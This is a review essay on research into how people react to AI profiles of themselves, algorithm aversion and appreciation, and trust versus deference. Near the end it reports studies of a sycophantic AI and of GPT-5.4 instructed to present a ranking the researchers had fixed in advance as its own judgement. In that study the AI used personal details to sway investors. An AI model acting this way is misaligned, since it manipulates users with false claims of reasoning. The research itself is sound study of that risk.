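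Both figures cover only the inferences that participants rated. Half of these had stood out to the participant, and the other half were the most sensitive of the rest, so a random sample would probably have caused less discomfort. ChatGPT itself may also make different inferences from the researchers' tool.

### Who else may use it

Participants rated each inference again for three possible uses: by the AI platform to improve later conversations, by advertisers to choose ads, and by outside tools to act on the person's behalf.

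| Average comfort, out of 5 | AI platform | Advertisers | Outside tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Inferences about relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| Inferences about interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

The gap between the platform and everyone else was the largest effect among these ratings. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the platform an average of 3.56. They saw their dealings with OpenAI as a trade they had chosen, giving up some privacy for useful help, and advertisers were not part of that trade. Several participants also feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses, such as a health problem or trouble managing time. OpenAI has already introduced ads that draw on the context of a conversation.

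Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of advertisers from dislike of advertising, because their design pairs each recipient with only one purpose. One participant found an ad less personally intrusive than an assistant that quietly changes how it talks to its user, which suggests that the platform's advantage depends on how it uses its inferences.

People also tended to be more comfortable with inferences that seemed useful (correlation 0.61). One participant was willing to overlook "being a little creeped out" by an assistant's memory if it saved time.

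### What eighteen people can show

Warshaw's team and Monteiro's each studied 18 people. That is enough to discover common reactions and the reasons behind them. If a share p of all users would react in a certain way, the chance that none of 18 randomly chosen users does so is

(1 − p)^18

A study of this size has a 0.2% chance of missing a reaction that 30% of users would have, a 15% chance of missing one that 10% would have, and a 40% chance of missing one that 5% would have. It will therefore find a common reaction such as worry about advertisers, but it could easily include nobody whom a profile would seriously distress.

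Eighteen people are too few to estimate precisely how common a reaction is. Seventeen of 18 is 94%, but the true share among people like Warshaw's volunteers could plausibly be from 73% to almost 100%. For the 14 of 18 who disliked at least one inference, the plausible range is 52% to 94%.

Twelve ratings from one person provide less information than twelve from different people, because ratings from the same person resemble one another. The usual adjustment divides the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If ρ were 0.3, a plausible but hypothetical value, the 215 ratings would provide as much information as 215 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 50 independent ones. The 77.2% accuracy figure would then have a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 6 for 215 independent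 ratings. The comparison between platform and advertisers is more reliable because every participant rated the same inferences for both, so differences between generous and severe raters cancel out.

Recruiting more participants in the same way would not remove the selection bias. Monteiro's participants had to submit their chat histories to a research tool, which people who are horrified by profiling are unlikely to do. They were also mostly young and very familiar with AI. Neither team asked a spouse or friend to describe the participants too. The studies therefore measure how accurate people found their profiles and how they felt about that, but don't show whether anyone thought the system knew them better than their friends and family did.

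### What a model associates with a name

Staufer and Morehouse (2026) used much less detailed descriptions in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* They asked 155 EU residents what they expected language models to know, and had another 303 try a tool on their own names. Each of the 303 entered a full name and chose three features from a list of 50, such as eye color, employer or date of birth. The tool tested GPT-4o with sentences about the named person and displayed its top guesses. GPT-4o had only the name and what it had learned in training to work from, with no chats or posts.

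Participants judged 45% of the top guesses correct. GPT-4o correctly identified the sex or gender of 94% of those who asked and the native language of about three-quarters, but it got only 2 of 44 dates of birth, 2 of 30 occupations and none of 47 heights right. Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among those who thought it did not, so much of the success probably came from the name. Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o was also often right about less common traits such as blue eyes, which it would have missed if it always guessed the most common answer. But a Finnish name makes blue eyes more likely, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out such cues.

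*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a follow-up paper by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), summarizes the result as 11 of 50 features predicted with at least 60% accuracy. According to the first paper's results, one of the eleven is the number of people the participant has killed. GPT-4o was right about this for seven of the eight people who asked, presumably because it guessed zero.

Few participants minded the results. They reported feeling neutral about 68% of them, called only 4% a violation of their privacy, and were unsure about another 9%. But these were mainly reactions to guesses about harmless features such as gender and hair color. In the survey, people had said they would be most concerned about a model that knew their phone number, home address or medical condition, yet fewer than 3% of those who used the tool chose to look up their phone number, and fewer than 3% chose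 to look up medical conditions.

Even so, 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them. Saying yes required nothing of them, and the question followed a short explanation of the legal right to be forgotten, which may have encouraged them to agree. Their reasons were mostly about ownership. Several wrote that the data was theirs and that only they should decide how it is used, a reason that applies whether or not the guess was accurate or upsetting.

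### Why a good fit proves little

Warshaw's volunteers who rarely posted or used only professional accounts also recognized themselves in their profiles. One, who had written few tweets, was "a little shocked that it works so well". The program might have done remarkably well with so little text, or it might have produced a description that fits almost anybody.

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer showed that people can accept a generic description as an accurate account of their own personality. He gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them what looked like an individual result. Every student received the same text, much of it from an astrology book, with statements such as that the reader is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated its accuracy above 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists call this tendency the Forer effect, or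 the Barnum effect after the showman P. T. Barnum.

*Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of Chinese social media users who have language models tell their fortunes, attributes much of the models' apparent accuracy to this effect. The models produce plausible, adaptable text that users connect to their own lives. Users remember the hits, such as a seemingly correct reference to changing schools in childhood, and forget or explain away the misses. They are also more likely to post about an astonishing hit than a miss, so other users mostly see successes.

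Attributing a prediction to an algorithm can lead people to believe it, even when nobody has analysed anything. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people complete sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. Each person then read made-up predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received flattering predictions, and the rest received unflattering ones.

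Women with a bachelor's degree, the baseline group in the statistical model, gave flattering predictions credited to AI an average validity rating of 5.10 out of 7. Predictions credited to astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and those credited to personality psychology scored about the same. People rated the invented AI predictions even higher for being personal than for being valid. They believed flattering predictions but were undecided about unflattering ones, which scored 1.19 points lower, at about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. The same tendency could lead Monteiro's participants to call an unwelcome inference inaccurate.

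Analytical thinkers were no more sceptical than others. The most superstitious participants rated the validity of AI predictions an estimated 1.6 points or so higher than the least superstitious. People who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, but this could partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings, since everyone answered the same questions about all three sources. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a thesis on the same experiment, Lee warns that the analysis could not remove the correlation between consecutive answers, which may limit the validity of the results. Nobody received a genuine prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have believed a real one more.

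A profile that seems to fit can be weak evidence that it is accurate. Suppose that 95% of people accept an accurate profile of themselves and 85% accept a generic one, and that a reader initially thinks hers is equally likely to be either. If she finds that it fits, the probability that it is accurate rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 53%. If she finds that it does not fit, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. These acceptance rates are invented, but whenever nearly everyone accepts a generic profile, a rejection is more informative than an acceptance.

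By this standard, Monteiro's accuracy ratings are more informative than Warshaw's, because Monteiro's participants rejected about one inference in six. Some of the inferences they accepted may still have been generic. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave email and the tool infers that she may feel work pressure while ill, which would be true of most people who write such an email.

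Language models can also seem personal by repeating what the user has just told them. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), researchers looked for recurring patterns in models' replies to people seeking empathy. One short template matched 88% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies and accounted for about half of the text in those it matched. The replies tended to open by paraphrasing the person's message and validating their feelings. A paraphrase of the person's own words is bound to fit, and it shows that the model has processed the message, but it adds nothing the person had left out.

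The remedy is to show people their own profile alongside a stranger's without telling them which is which. If a woman rates hers 4.4 out of 5 and the stranger's 4.2, only the difference of 0.2 reflects anything specific to her. Ahn and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped predictions between participants, but a blind test would apply it to what people believe. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) uses a related blind design, in which a language model answers questions about values as the participant would, using different sets of evidence about that person.

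### Users who reject the claim to understand them

Other people instead deny that the system understands them at all. In the summer of 2024, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026, *Rewriting the Self*) had 28 people, 27 of them graduate students, write about something stressful that had happened to them. GPT-4o then rewrote each story in a more constructive light, in the first person, as if the participant had written it.

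The rewriting reduced the intensity of people's emotions by an average of 1.39 points on a ten-point scale, and on a five-point scale it brought the text 0.61 points closer to the person they wanted to be. But it also moved the text 1.29 points away from the person they felt they were, and their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points. Many of Yang's participants got some relief from a story they did not think was quite true, whereas Warshaw's volunteers had thought their profiles were true but had not quite welcomed them.

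Several participants objected less to mistakes than to the pretence of knowing them. One said the model "knows nothing about me beyond the written text" and so had no business speaking as "I". Another compared it to people who claim to know what one is going through when they do not. This participant was open to the same suggestions if they were not written as though the participant were speaking, and was also amazed that the model had used the word "often" to describe a feeling, because it captured something that a flat statement would have missed. One person can evidently feel understood and resent the claim to understand within an hour. Other participants simply felt heard.

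A participant whose visa status prevented a visit home called the rewritten story's promise of ways to stay connected "empty talk", because the model had not accounted for the problem being outside his control. An assistant with a record of his visa status might have avoided that mistake, and many participants wanted the tool to have more information about them. Some would not trust its advice unless it had access to material such as their old journals. But more information would not persuade everyone. One participant did not care what an AI system thought, "because it doesn't think", and gave a stranger's praise little more weight. The same participant accepted that encouragement from someone whose opinion mattered could sink in somewhat.

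## Choosing between a friend's judgement and an algorithm's

People can accept an algorithm's description of them and still ask their friends for advice. Having to choose between the two is a stronger test of their trust in the algorithm, because following it means setting aside a friend's recommendation or their own judgement. The results of experiments on such choices seem to conflict. In some, people avoid algorithms that would serve them better, while in others they take advice more readily when they think it came from an algorithm. However, the experiments differ in what the algorithm predicted, whom the prediction was about, and whose judgement was the alternative.

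### When preferring a friend is a mistake

Preferring a friend's judgement to an algorithm's is algorithm aversion only if the algorithm is at least as good, and that has to be checked. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite a 2001 comparison by Sinha and Swearingen in which people preferred their friends' book and film recommendations to those of online systems. They did so even when they didn't know where a recommendation came from, so they preferred their friends' recommendations because those were better, not out of prejudice against machines.

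A person can also have good reason to ask a friend whose picks are somewhat worse. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two motives for avoiding an algorithm: a belief that it is less able, and a dislike of choosing an algorithm whatever its ability. Take a woman who wants a film for the evening. By her own lights, she should ask her friend when

(a − f) × G < c

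Here a and f are her estimates of the chances that the algorithm and the friend will pick a film she enjoys. G is how much more an enjoyable film is worth to her than a dull one, and c is what she would lose by not asking the friend. Suppose a is 70%, f is 60% and G is $20. The algorithm's advantage is then worth $2 to her. If she values talking the film over with her friend at $3, she is right to ask the friend.

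She makes a mistake if her beliefs about a and f are wrong, perhaps because she overrates how well her friend knows her taste, and better information could correct that. If c is only a distaste for machines, information will change her choice only when the algorithm's lead outweighs the distaste. The leads in the studies of Facebook Likes and similar data were small, so even a mild distaste could often lead her to choose her friend's judgement.

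Antoniou tested for aversion to algorithms by having people evaluate answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers, but people may react differently when the questions are about themselves.

### Predicting which jokes a friend will like

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, tested whether an algorithm outperforms friends at predicting which jokes someone will find funny, and whether people then use it. They chose jokes because humans should have many advantages at this task.

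The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of their experiments in a column in Valley News (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of people who had come to a Chicago museum together, most of them friends or relatives. Partners sat out of each other's sight and rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings, chosen at random, and predicted the other eight. This produced 976 predictions, most of them by someone who knew the person well.

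The recommender started from the same four ratings and knew nothing else about the person. Its advantage was a set of ratings of the same jokes by 454 people, from which it had learned how ratings of any four jokes relate to ratings of the rest. With a single known joke, the calculation would look like this:

predicted rating = average rating of the new joke + w × (her rating of the known joke − its average rating)

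The weight w comes from the data. Suppose people who rate a certain pun 10 points above average tend to rate the boomerang joke 4 points above average, so w is 0.4. If a woman rated the pun 30 points above average, and the boomerang joke averages 48 out of 100, her predicted rating for the boomerang joke is 48 + 0.4 × 30 = 60.

The partners predicted fairly well, but the recommender was clearly more accurate. The researchers ran several more tests with thousands of people, and the recommender was more accurate every time, whether it was tested against strangers, friends, relatives or spouses. The 454 raters included the museum visitors, so the museum test was fair only if the system had not been trained on the ratings it had to predict. Researchers usually avoid this problem by leaving a person's own answers out of the training data.

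The recommender may have done better largely because it had more information about the jokes. A husband knows his wife's sense of humor, but he doesn't know how 454 people rated the boomerang joke. As in the example of chocolate and dentists, the averages alone can earn a good score. Giving the husband the average ratings too would show which of them could better predict his wife's particular taste. The recommender could also only predict reactions to jokes that many people had already rated, so it would have no ratings to use for a joke the husband heard at work that morning.

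Someone who just wants a good joke would do best to use the recommender, yet people were reluctant to rely on it. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that it is easier to understand how humans make recommendations. They conclude that people must understand a recommender as well as find it accurate.

People may be wrong to believe that they understand a friend's judgement better than an algorithm's. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand and partly because they wrongly think they understand how human doctors decide. People probably have the same illusion about friends and family. If a man asks his wife how she knew he would laugh, she may answer that it was his kind of joke. That explains almost nothing, but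 he can imagine judging her in the same way, so he feels that he understands. A joke recommender's method can be stated in one sentence: it uses the ratings of several hundred people to work out how someone who liked four particular jokes tends to rate others.

### After the algorithm makes a mistake

People find out that a film recommendation was bad when they watch the film. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied how seeing an algorithm's mistakes affects people's willingness to use it. In three of their five studies, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how business students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. The researchers also built a statistical model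 that made the same forecasts from the same information.

In four of the studies, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts alongside the true answers, another made their own forecasts and saw the true answers, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own, except in one study, where the alternative to the model was an earlier participant's forecasts.

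The model was more accurate in every study. Its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the humans' forecasts. For the states, the figures were 0.92 and 0.69. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's and the human's results, 610 saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

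Seeing mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model much more than in themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen none and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, which had larger errors than the model's. This second difference was small enough to be chance.

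Unrealistic expectations may partly explain why people are put off by a model after seeing it err. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. Even after seeing the results, people's expectations remained far too high. But disappointment that the model isn't perfect can't be the full explanation, because seeing it err also put off people who still thought it more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast.

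Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model make mistakes. This looks like the second of Antoniou's motives, a reluctance to choose an algorithm even when the two seem equally able, although a five-point confidence scale may be too coarse to register small differences in confidence.

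None of the human forecasters was a friend, and none of the forecasts was about the participant, so applying these results to a recommender takes some guesswork. They suggest that people will lose more trust in a recommender than in a friend after the same mistake. How often people notice a mistake depends on what the system predicts. A bad restaurant tip is obvious by the end of the meal, but people may never discover that a conscientiousness score is wrong. They might therefore stop using a restaurant recommender that predicts their tastes better than their partner does, and keep believing a personality profile that is less accurate than their partner's judgement.

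Explaining an algorithm does not always make people more willing to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable with a simple, transparent algorithm, or may be less willing to use it because its simplicity makes it obvious that it will sometimes be wrong.

### The same advice with a different label

Logg and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people who had seen no mistakes. They gave participants identical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true because the advice was an average of many people's estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. They then measured the weight of advice, which is how far each person moved from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Participants gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from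 an algorithm, an effect called algorithm appreciation.

| What people estimated | Weight when credited to an algorithm | Weight when credited to people |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers chose the dating task because it was the most subjective they could think of. The 286 participants each read a description of Julia or Mike and saw a photograph of a possible date. They predicted, on scales up to 100, how attractive and how funny Julia or Mike would find this person, and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. The advice they then received was the average guess of 48 earlier participants. For the attractiveness of Julia's date, it was 54. Someone whose first guess was 74 would typically have ended at about 66 if told the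 advice came from an algorithm, and at about 69 if told it came from people.

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people's advice to receive 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it received 0.12 less.

The experiment provides little evidence about how people treat friends' advice, though. Neither the participants nor the 48 people whose advice they discounted had ever met Julia, and nobody was predicting anything about the participants' own love lives. The descriptions of Julia and Mike were the same except for the pronouns, so there was presumably no real date to check the advice against.

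People were less willing to use an algorithm when it would replace their own judgement rather than another person's. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues but did not show them any results. When choosing what to base their bonus on, 88% picked the model over another participant's estimate, and 66% picked it over their own. This agrees with the earlier work, in which people who had not yet seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent.

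A friend's advice would probably fall somewhere between a stranger's advice and a person's own judgement, but these experiments did not include friends. The 66% may also be too high for questions of taste, because few participants probably knew much about airline passengers, while most people have good reason to think they know what they like.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues found that people can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still use it too little. They told some of 671 participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person out of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. The first group gave the advice a weight of 0.24, and the second gave it 0.34. To be as accurate as possible, people should move about halfway toward one stranger's estimate (a weight of 0.5) and all the way to an average of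 314 (a weight of 1). Participants therefore fell short by 0.26 with the person's advice and by 0.66 with the algorithm's.

In another experiment, 70 professional forecasters working in US national security gave little weight to advice from people or from an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had received the algorithm's advice. People who see themselves as the experts on their own character may also give little weight to advice, although Logg and colleagues did not test this.

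### The fear of being treated like everyone else

Subjectivity seems to matter more when the advice is for oneself. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They tested this with four Facebook ads offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. Boston University's summary of the work reports that people were more likely to click on the dating ad when a human gave the advice, but the source made no difference for financial advice. Describing a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it.

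Participants in the dating experiment by Logg and colleagues readily took an algorithm's advice about Julia's love life, while Facebook users preferred a human's advice about their own. The studies also used different measures. Clicks show interest in an offer of advice, while weight of advice shows how much people use advice they already have. Even so, the results could well differ because of whose love life was involved.

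In 2019 the marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported that people prefer medical care from a human to care from an equally accurate AI system. They attributed this to uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about one's own case. The preference disappeared when people were choosing for somebody else, when the researchers described the AI system's care as personalized, or when the system only supported a doctor's decision. NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi works, advises companies to make their medical AI seem more personalized and to have physicians endorse its recommendations.

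The worry is sometimes justified. The models Di Cursi and colleagues tested tended to make unusual people look average, whereas a husband already knows which of his wife's habits are odd.

Longoni and her co-authors also claimed that people resisted medical AI even when they knew it was better than the human. Pezzo and Beckstead disputed this using the same data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020). In three experiments, about skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the second. When the first provider was a human and the second was an AI system with a slightly better record, average ratings were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25. When the AI's record was much better, they were 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48.

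So people did choose the better judge. The original claim rested on a different comparison of the same ratings, in which people preferred a superior AI system less strongly than an equally superior human. Both findings are true. In these experiments, people gave up only a little accuracy to have a human, and the effect of accuracy was two to three times as large as the effect of having an AI provider. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) describe resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, which amounts to a moderate c in the film example.

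Participants in these experiments read the providers' success rates before choosing. Hardly anyone has such figures for both their spouse and a recommendation algorithm. A man may have a vague impression that his wife usually gets his birthday present right, but he can't compare her choice with the one an algorithm would have made. The experiments are evidence that people follow the better judge when they know which one it is, but not that they will do so at home without those figures.

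### What the meta-analyses find

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when AI seems more capable at the task and the task doesn't seem to require personalization, meaning attention to the individual's particular circumstances. Otherwise, people prefer a human. The researchers tested this on 163 studies, which covered more than 82,000 reactions and 93 kinds of decision (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each kind of decision on how capable AI seemed and how much personalization the decision needed.

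The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary). A positive d means people preferred AI. The table shows the averages under three checks of the analysis.

| How the task seems | Split at the median ratings | Without 8 outliers | Better-quality studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalization unnecessary | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
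| AI more capable, personalization needed | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| AI less capable, personalization needed | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| AI less capable, personalization unnecessary | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that when one random person rates the AI system and another rates the human, the system gets the higher rating about 58% of the time. At a d of −0.43, it does so about 38% of the time. The effects are moderate, and many people go against the average.

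When a task needs personalization, how capable people think AI is makes almost no difference to whether they choose it, so they may be reluctant to use a system even if it knows them better than their friends do. Yet the medical participants came to favor the AI system once they read that it was more accurate. Perhaps a stated success rate does more than a general impression of AI's ability to overcome people's wish for individual treatment. The meta-analysis cannot show whether the participants who considered AI capable were the ones who chose it, because its coders rated kinds of decision rather than each participant's beliefs.

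Qin and colleagues also tested whether emotion, rather than personalization, could explain their results, and found that it could not. When AI seemed more capable and the task involved strong emotions, people on average slightly preferred AI (d = 0.18), although the true effect could plausibly be zero. This counts against the idea that people simply want to keep AI out of emotional tasks.

The meta-analysis includes the studies by Yeomans, Dietvorst, Logg, Castelo and Longoni and their colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation of their results. The group of results most relevant to person models, in which AI seems capable and the task is personal, is the smallest. Without the outliers, it contains 14 samples and 3,400 people.

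*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. On average, people slightly preferred humans to AI (d = −0.21). If one rating of an AI system and one of a human were drawn at random, the AI's would be higher about 44% of the time. Responses varied with the domain and with the label that researchers gave the AI. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

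Participants in an experiment have no history with the "algorithm" and must imagine what it is. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for two years doesn't have to imagine it, so the average reaction to a label may be a poor guide to her choice between the chatbot and her sister. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, reports that people may accept AI as a tool or as an agent that makes decisions itself. A ranked list of films is clearly a tool, while an assistant that buys the tickets unprompted is closer to an agent, even if both use the same model of the person's taste.

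### When the system itself is personalized

Few tasks need more attention to the individual than predicting a person's tastes, choices or character. Qin and colleagues' framework therefore predicts that people will prefer their friends' judgement, even if they believe the system is more accurate. The joke study and the dating ads fit this prediction. Some reactions to profiles fit it less well. Warshaw's volunteers, for example, deferred to a program's description of them, but they could not choose a friend's judgement instead.

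The prediction also depends on why people want a human for personal tasks. Lu's explanation is that people see AI as impersonal and mechanical and feel it "can't grasp their personal situations". If that is the only reason, a system that remembers a user's grandchildren and her hatred of cilantro should weaken the preference for a human. The medical experiment supports this, since describing the care as personalized removed the preference, although the experiment changed only the description.

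Alternatively, people may want someone who knows them, and accurate predictions may be only part of what they get from such a person. If so, an algorithm would not be an adequate substitute, however much detail it stored about them. A husband's guess about what his wife would like for dinner also shows that he has paid attention, and she may value that more than the dinner.

The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues can't show which explanation is right, because its newest studies date from 2022, two years before ChatGPT began to keep notes about its users. The 2026 study by Yang and colleagues provides hints of support for both explanations, though no participant had to choose between its rewriting tool and a friend. Many participants wanted the tool to know more about them, which fits the first explanation, but one did not care what any AI system thought.

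Personalization could also change how people react to mistakes. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. When the forecasts concerned students, they also thought that humans were better at treating each case individually, but not when the forecasts concerned states. An assistant that keeps to a correction would undermine these beliefs, while one that suggests grunge again after the user has explained that the earlier request was for his nephew would confirm them. That mistake would probably also be harder to forgive than a wrong guess about airline passengers, because it is about the user himself.

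One choice could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a man learns that he enjoyed eight out of ten restaurants his AI assistant picked and six out of ten his wife picked. He is traveling for work and will eat alone, so he won't miss an evening with her by ignoring her advice. If he had doubted only that a machine could know his taste, he should now follow the assistant. If he still texts his wife for a recommendation, he wants something from her besides a good restaurant.

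## Trust and deference toward an assistant that knows its user

A man who learns that his AI assistant picks better restaurants for him than his wife does may trust it (an attitude), defer to it (a behaviour), or both. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the same distinction between trust and reliance.

Trust and deference often go together. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which trust in an AI system predicts reliance on it, including when the system is wrong. But this link doesn't show that changing a person's trust will change what that person does. Someone who knows little about a subject may both trust an adviser and follow its advice because she has nothing else to go on. To find out whether trust causes deference, researchers have to change people's trust and measure whether their deference changes too.

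### Lower trust, similar deference

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to agree with its users. Some of them saw a warning label meant to lower their trust. The two stronger labels lowered people's moral trust (their belief that the system is honest and well-meaning) by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and their trust in its performance by 0.11. The labels had little effect on how far the system's advice swayed people, and they did not make people feel less understood.

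This is weaker evidence than it looks, because trust fell by only 0.18 standard deviations. If trust drives deference and the two correlate at 0.5, that fall would lower deference by only about 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment with some 650 people in each group would fail to detect an effect of that size more often than not.

### Arguments fitted to the user's life

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which deference rose but trust hardly changed. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three real drug companies, with their names hidden, as long-term investments. Each company had a card with its market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. The researchers chose comparably attractive companies so that people could defend any order, and participants' first rankings included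 all six possible orders.

Each participant then spent up to ten minutes chatting with GPT-5.4, which argued for a particular ranking, and afterwards ranked the companies again. The researchers had chosen the AI's ranking in advance by rotating through the six possible orders, regardless of the participant, and instructed the AI to present it as its own judgement.

The experiment varied two kinds of personalization separately, so its four groups of 60 participants got one kind, the other, both or neither. In the first kind, the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's life. It received their answers to questions about age, job, income, household, location and values, and had to tie every reply to at least one concrete fact about them. It might tell someone that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". In the second kind, the AI adapted its writing style to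 the participant's Big Five scores, so a very extraverted person got exclamation marks and emojis. The evidence and the order of the arguments were the same in all four groups.

| | AI without details of the participant's life | AI with these details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement toward the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
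| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Moral trust in the AI (0 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Liked the AI (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |

With 120 people in each column, the true difference in changed rankings, estimated at 24 percentage points, could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 36. The researchers measured movement by adding up how many places each company stood from its place in the AI's ranking. For example, someone who ranked the companies B, A, C when the AI ranked them A, B, C started 2 places away. On average, participants started about 2.65 places away, so they closed roughly 37% of the gap when the AI lacked personal details and 56% when it had them. These percentages can be read much like a weight of advice.

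The difference in trust is far too small to explain the rise from 35.0% to 59.2%. If people's readiness to reconsider follows a bell curve, that rise takes a shift of about 0.62 standard deviations. If trust and readiness correlate at 0.5, as assumed before, trust would have to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations to produce the shift on its own. Trust in the AI's performance rose by 0.12, and the true rise was probably below 0.4.

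Participants also noticed the personalization, although nobody had told them. When asked whether the recommendation drew on information about them, they answered 3.39 out of 7 on average without the personal details and 5.57 with them. Those who received the tailored arguments also felt more influenced, but noticing the influence did not stop them from changing their minds. The changed rankings may explain some of the increase in felt influence, since the questions asked whether the AI had affected the participant's ranking, and someone who had just changed it had good reason to agree.

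Tailoring changed how participants ranked the companies but not how likely they said they were to invest in them. Participants rated that likelihood for each company from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the ratings shifted toward the AI's view by 27.4 points without the personal details and 27.6 points with them. The choice was hypothetical, and people may give way more easily when they have no money at stake and see three reasonable options.

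The researchers fixed the AI's ranking without regard to the participants, so it could not have suited them better when the AI mentioned their jobs and families. But a participant who reads that company A suits a nurse with two children may reasonably assume that the AI considered her work and her children when it ranked A first. The AI used those details only to present a ranking it already had. Her extra deference would make sense if the AI had used them to choose its advice, and she had no way to tell that it hadn't.

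Participants who started further from the AI's ranking thought the AI was less right (a correlation of −0.23) but moved further toward its ranking, partly because they had more room to move. The share of the gap that participants closed did not depend on where they started, and those who thought the AI was less right closed about as large a share as the others.

Trust and deference also varied with investors' experience, in opposite directions. Those who called themselves advanced or expert reported higher moral trust in the AI than the rest (5.46 against 4.75), but felt less influenced by it (4.29 against 5.14). They also changed their rankings less often (38.6% of the time against 52.0%), though that difference may be due to chance. Experienced investors may have felt safe thinking well of the AI because they had their own grounds for disagreeing with it.

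Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had a much smaller effect. It raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 40.8% to 53.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes. Trust in the AI's performance was 5.32 without the matched style and 5.33 with it.

### Shared opinions and shared personality

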